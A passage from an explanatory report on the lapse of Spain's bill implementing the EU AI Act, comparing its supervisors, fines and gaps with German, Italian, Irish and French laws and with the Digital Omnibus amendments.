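The new cabinet could then approve the old text and send it to Congress as a new bill. If it kept most of the text, it could reuse much of the preparatory work, but substantial changes would probably require new opinions from the advisory bodies. Some changes are unavoidable because the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, after the bill was published. The drafters would have to check every cross-reference again, and could correct the citation in article 17 at the same time.

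A parliamentary group could also present the text as its own proposal. The PSOE may well do this, if only to put the new government under pressure. But Congress first votes on whether to consider such proposals, and the PP and Vox could reject this one in that vote.

The quickest route would be a decree-law, an emergency measure that takes effect at once but that Congress must ratify within 30 days by a simple majority. The Constitution does not allow decree-laws to affect fundamental rights or the electoral system, so the three organic provisions would have to wait. A decree-law could probably name the supervisors and set the fines. The government would have to show an urgent need, and opponents could argue that Spain's own delay had created the urgency.

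A reintroduced bill can still fail. Spain's cinema law lapsed when parliament was dissolved in 2023, and elDiario.es reported that it lapsed again in 2026.

### What can Spain enforce without the law?

The AI Act's duties still bind companies and public bodies in Spain, and its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. But fines require a statute that Spain has not passed, so AESIA can advise companies but cannot punish them under the Act. The bill's division of supervision among authorities also has no legal force.

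Other laws fill part of the gap.

| Situation | What remains possible in Spain |
|---|---|
| An employer uses AI to read employees' emotions | The AEPD can act under data protection law if the system processes personal data |
| A company publishes an unlabelled deepfake of a rival's chief executive | The executive can sue over damage to reputation or misuse of their image, and the rival can sue for unfair competition |
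| Recruitment software discriminates against women | Equality and employment law apply as they would to a human recruiter |
| AI makes a toy or medical device unsafe | Existing product regulators can act under product safety law |
| A chatbot hides the fact that it is a machine | Consumer law may apply if the deception affects a purchase; otherwise there may be no remedy |

The gap is therefore smallest where AI uses personal data or causes a recognised kind of harm, and largest where the AI Act created a new duty, such as labelling. Employees have some separate protection under a 2021 law, cited in the bill's preamble, that entitles workers' representatives to information about algorithms affecting working conditions. Another rule, which took effect on 5 October 2026, the day Sánchez announced the election, requires companies to explain in writing the algorithms involved in decisions about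 each person's employment, according to González Senosiain.

A later law could not fully close the gap, because Spain's Constitution forbids retroactive penalties. If a company used a banned system in 2025 but stopped before the new law took effect, no authority could fine it under that law. If the company kept using the system, authorities could fine it only for what it did after the law took effect.

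The lapse also removed provisions that had little to do with companies. The bill would have required ministries to list their AI systems and appoint an AI delegate, and it would have given the tax administration a secrecy clause. AEDAF's main objection is therefore moot for now, although deputies never voted on it.

The European Commission cannot fine Spanish companies on Spain's behalf, except over general-purpose models. It can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to meet its obligations, and the court can eventually impose financial penalties on the state. Each state must also report every two years on its AI authorities' resources, and the Commission passes the report to a board of member states that can recommend improvements, according to the dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados. Neither procedure would let a Spanish authority fine anyone before Spain had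 passed its own rules.

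## How does it compare with other member states' laws?

Germany can already impose the fines that Spain cannot, because its implementing act took effect on 29 July 2026, ten weeks before Spain's bill lapsed. Italy, Ireland and France had not finished their penalty rules by August 2026, but each had a text before its parliament, whereas Spain must now start again.

### Four routes to a national law

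Germany passed an ordinary act of parliament. The government's bill is dated 13 February 2026 (Bundesrat, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The Bundestag, the elected chamber, adopted it on 11 June (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and the federal gazette published it on 28 July, less than six months after the bill's date. Germany still missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for every member state to name its authorities and set its penalties.

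Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 sets broad principles for developing and using AI and leaves the technical work to the government. Its article 24 authorises the government to adapt Italian law to the AI Act by decree. The cabinet approved a draft decree on the authorities' powers on 10 June 2026 and sent it to both chambers on 3 July, according to the background dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados. Parliament gives an opinion on such a decree but does not vote on it, so an Italian government with a weak majority can still adopt it. The authorisation ran for a year from October 2025, so the decree may have taken effect since the dossier appeared in August.

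Ireland designated its supervisors through regulations in July 2025, just before the EU deadline. A separate bill to set penalties and create an independent AI Office reached the Dáil, the lower house, on 24 June 2026.

Spain could perhaps have copied Ireland's first step and named supervisors by decree. The government argues in the bill's preamble that effective supervision needs a statute. But article 5.9 would let the cabinet choose the supervisor of any newly banned practice by simple agreement, which suggests that naming a supervisor does not in itself require parliament. Naming the CGPJ would probably still have required a law, because it is a constitutional body. A decree naming the other supervisors could not have introduced fines, but companies would at least have known whom to deal with.

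France put its AI provisions into a bill that also adapts its rules on energy, transport, health, farming and fishing to EU law. The version that the Senate passed at first reading would amend several existing laws, including the consumer code, and authorise the government to adopt whatever else the AI Act requires. AI rules in a bill like this can pass with little attention, but they can also be delayed by a dispute about farming.

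The table shows the position in August 2026 for Italy, Ireland and France. The French entry on supervision is based on a plan the government announced in 2025.

| Country | Legal status | Lead supervisor and its independence | Other supervisors | Fines on public bodies | Additions beyond the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Bill lapsed in October 2026 | AESIA, attached to the digital ministry; reform promised | Five other named bodies, regional data agencies, product regulators | No | Inventory of state AI; AI delegates |
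| Germany | Act in force | Bundesnetzagentur, with an independent chamber for sensitive fields | Financial supervisor, product regulators, regional authorities | No | No general inventory or AI delegates |
| Italy | Law in force; decree on powers pending | National cybersecurity agency, under the prime minister | Digital agency, financial supervisors | Not settled | Deepfake crime; rules for professions and children |
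| Ireland | Supervisors designated; bill pending | Planned AI Office, independent by statute | Existing regulators | Not settled | None among the bill's main aims |
| France | Bill pending | Consumer protection directorate, inside the economy ministry | Existing regulators | Not settled | Older law on public algorithms |

### Who supervises the police and the tax office?

Germany set up a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and post, to oversee AI in policing and the other fields where the AI Act requires independent supervision. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the agency's president and two vice-presidents the chamber's members. They may not take instructions from anyone and must report to the Bundestag every year. Staff working for the chamber answer only to them.

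This was quick because it required no new institution. But the same three people run the rest of the agency, where the act does not guarantee their independence. The chamber also may not examine whether the police met the legal conditions for using biometric identification in a particular case. Spain's bill relied on the CGPJ and the AEPD, which were already independent of the government. That is the stronger design for policing and borders. For most other systems, Germany has the same weakness as Spain, because its guarantee covers only the chamber's work.

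Germany's system is also less centralised than it looks. The Bundesnetzagentur is the default supervisor, but the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, and product regulators supervise AI in the products they already regulate. The 16 federal states supervise AI that their public bodies use and AI in journalism and media advertising. A company selling software to schools across Germany could therefore deal with more authorities than it would in Spain.

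The German rules and the Spanish bill both protect the tax administration, but in different ways. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority has broken the AI Act, it may act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they cannot agree by the agency's deadline, the ministry takes over the case and in effect supervises its own tax officials. But German tax authorities must hand over data covered by tax secrecy when a supervisor gives good reasons for needing it. AESIA would have kept its formal powers under the Spanish bill, but the bill's secrecy clause might have prevented it from seeing the relevant files. The German rule on access to information is better, because a supervisor can do little about a system it cannot examine.

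### Does any of the four fine public bodies?

Germany's act rules out fines on federal and regional public bodies, both for breaches listed in the AI Act and for the smaller offences that Germany added. Italy, Ireland and France had no final rule on such fines by August 2026. Spain's choice to issue warnings instead of fines was therefore not unusually lenient, though Spanish critics could still object to it.

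Before acting against a German public body, the supervisor must also inform the authority that oversees it and allow time for a reply. The supervisor can skip this step in an emergency or when the public interest requires it, unless the body is a law enforcement authority.

Germany and Spain may differ on whether state-owned companies can be fined. The German act takes its definition of public bodies from data protection law, which treats public enterprises as private ones when they compete in a market. If courts read the two laws together, a German counterpart of Correos could be fined like its competitors. Spain's article 39 has no comparable rule.

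### How far do the fines differ?

For most breaches by companies, Germany applies the maximum fines set in the AI Act. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion that published an unlabelled deepfake could be fined up to €60 million there, or 3% of its turnover. Under the Spanish bill, the maximum would have been €20 million.

The Spanish bill was much harsher on some other breaches. The AI Act sets the amounts of fines only for the duties it lists and leaves the remaining penalties to member states. One duty not on the list is assessing effects on fundamental rights, which a bank must do before it uses a high-risk system to rate borrowers. Germany caps the fine for skipping this assessment at €50,000, while the Spanish bill capped it at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

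The same German limit applies to companies that refuse to explain certain high-risk decisions to the people affected, such as rejected borrowers. The AI Act creates this right to an explanation, but the Spanish bill does not make ignoring it an offence. This omission is more serious than the lower ceilings, because people often need an explanation to challenge a decision.

German law also entitles complainants to slightly more information. The central complaints office must tell them which authority has received their case, whereas the Spanish bill only required AESIA to pass it on. Neither text expressly requires that complainants be told the outcome.

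### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act while the Spanish bill was in Congress. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
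|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original AI Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, including deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

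EU legislators said the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Spain was one of those states.

The delay makes the lapse of the Spanish bill less damaging. Most of the offences in the bill concern high-risk systems, and companies will not have to meet the main requirements for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest. A new Spanish government therefore has about a year to pass a law before the lack of offences for high-risk systems matters. It has no such margin for the bans or the transparency duties. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments did not suspend any obligation that already applied.

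The Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. That office, not AESIA, would usually supervise a chatbot from a large model developer. The Spanish bill's preamble excludes such cases, but article 5 still gives AESIA responsibility for every system with transparency duties. A new text should make the exception explicit.

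AI in machinery is now largely outside the AI Act and will fall under the EU's machinery rules instead. The Spanish bill would still have worked after this change, because it identifies product regulators by referring to a list in the AI Act, which the Omnibus has shortened.

The German act already mentions machinery supervisors separately. The Spanish dossier cites a committee report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), as evidence that the act took account of the Omnibus before the EU had formally adopted it. Spain's ministers also knew of the coming changes when they approved the bill, because the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) had already announced the May deal, including a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

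### Would article 14 have missed the new bans?

The Omnibus added two banned practices to article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI that creates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as "nudifier" apps do. Point (bb) covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks either ban if its system is designed for these purposes, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for these purposes, so someone who generates such an image by accident is not liable.

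Article 14 of the Spanish bill lists the banned practices it punishes one by one, from point (a) to point (h), and omits (ba) and (bb). The article opens with a general reference to the AI Act's banned practices, which a prosecutor could cite, but the list then narrows that reference, and Spanish law forbids authorities to extend an offence by analogy.

The bill does provide for new bans in article 5.9, under which AESIA would supervise any practice the EU banned later, until the cabinet chose another supervisor. If a company sold a nudifier app in Spain, AESIA could investigate and use its powers under EU law to have the app withdrawn. Defying certain orders made under those powers would be a serious offence. But AESIA could not impose the bill's highest fines, which apply only to the older bans.

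The labelling offence would help victims of fake nude images only a little. A company that published such images without a label could be fined, but it could avoid that offence by adding one, which would leave the victim no better off. Criminal law and privacy law would still apply, and for child abuse material criminal law matters far more than an administrative fine.

Germany avoided the problem by tying its main fines to article 99 of the AI Act, which covers every practice banned by article 5 without listing the points. Spain could do the same by deleting the letters from article 14. The defect has had no effect because the bill never became law, but it would matter if a new government reused the text.

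### Does Spain lead Europe in AI regulation?

In 2023 Spain had a good claim to be ahead of other member states in preparing to supervise the AI Act. According to the bill's preamble, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, AESIA's statute dates from August 2023 and the decree on the test environment from November 2023. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024. Germany gave the Bundesnetzagentur its powers under the Act almost three years after Spain approved AESIA's statute.

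Spain has since lost that lead. Ireland designated its supervisors in July 2025, Italy passed a national AI law two months later, and Germany had penalties in force by the summer of 2026. When López said in September 2026 that Spain was "very well positioned" on regulation, AESIA still could not fine anyone under the AI Act. Spain still benefits from having prepared early, because the agency has had time to recruit staff and test its methods, but a company deciding whether to obey a ban will care more about the penalty than about how long the supervisor has existed.

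### Does the bill go further than EU law requires?

For private companies, the bill differed little from other member states' laws, and the comparison with Germany supports the government on this point. The bill would have punished some breaches more severely than German law does, but the underlying duties come from the EU. In other respects it was more lenient.

Italy went much further than Spain. Its Law 132 makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading a deepfake of them without their consent. It also requires professionals such as lawyers to tell clients when they use AI, and children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use it. Objections to national rules on top of the AI Act are therefore stronger against Italy than against Spain.

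Spain did propose more for its own administration than the EU requires. The German act has no general inventory of public AI systems and does not require ministries to appoint an AI delegate. France relies partly on voluntary charters for AI in government, which the Spanish dossier describes as a way of sharing good practice. But since 2016, French law has also required public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and, on request, to explain its main rules. This gives the person affected a way to find out how a system was used, while Spain's inventory would have let the public see that it existed.
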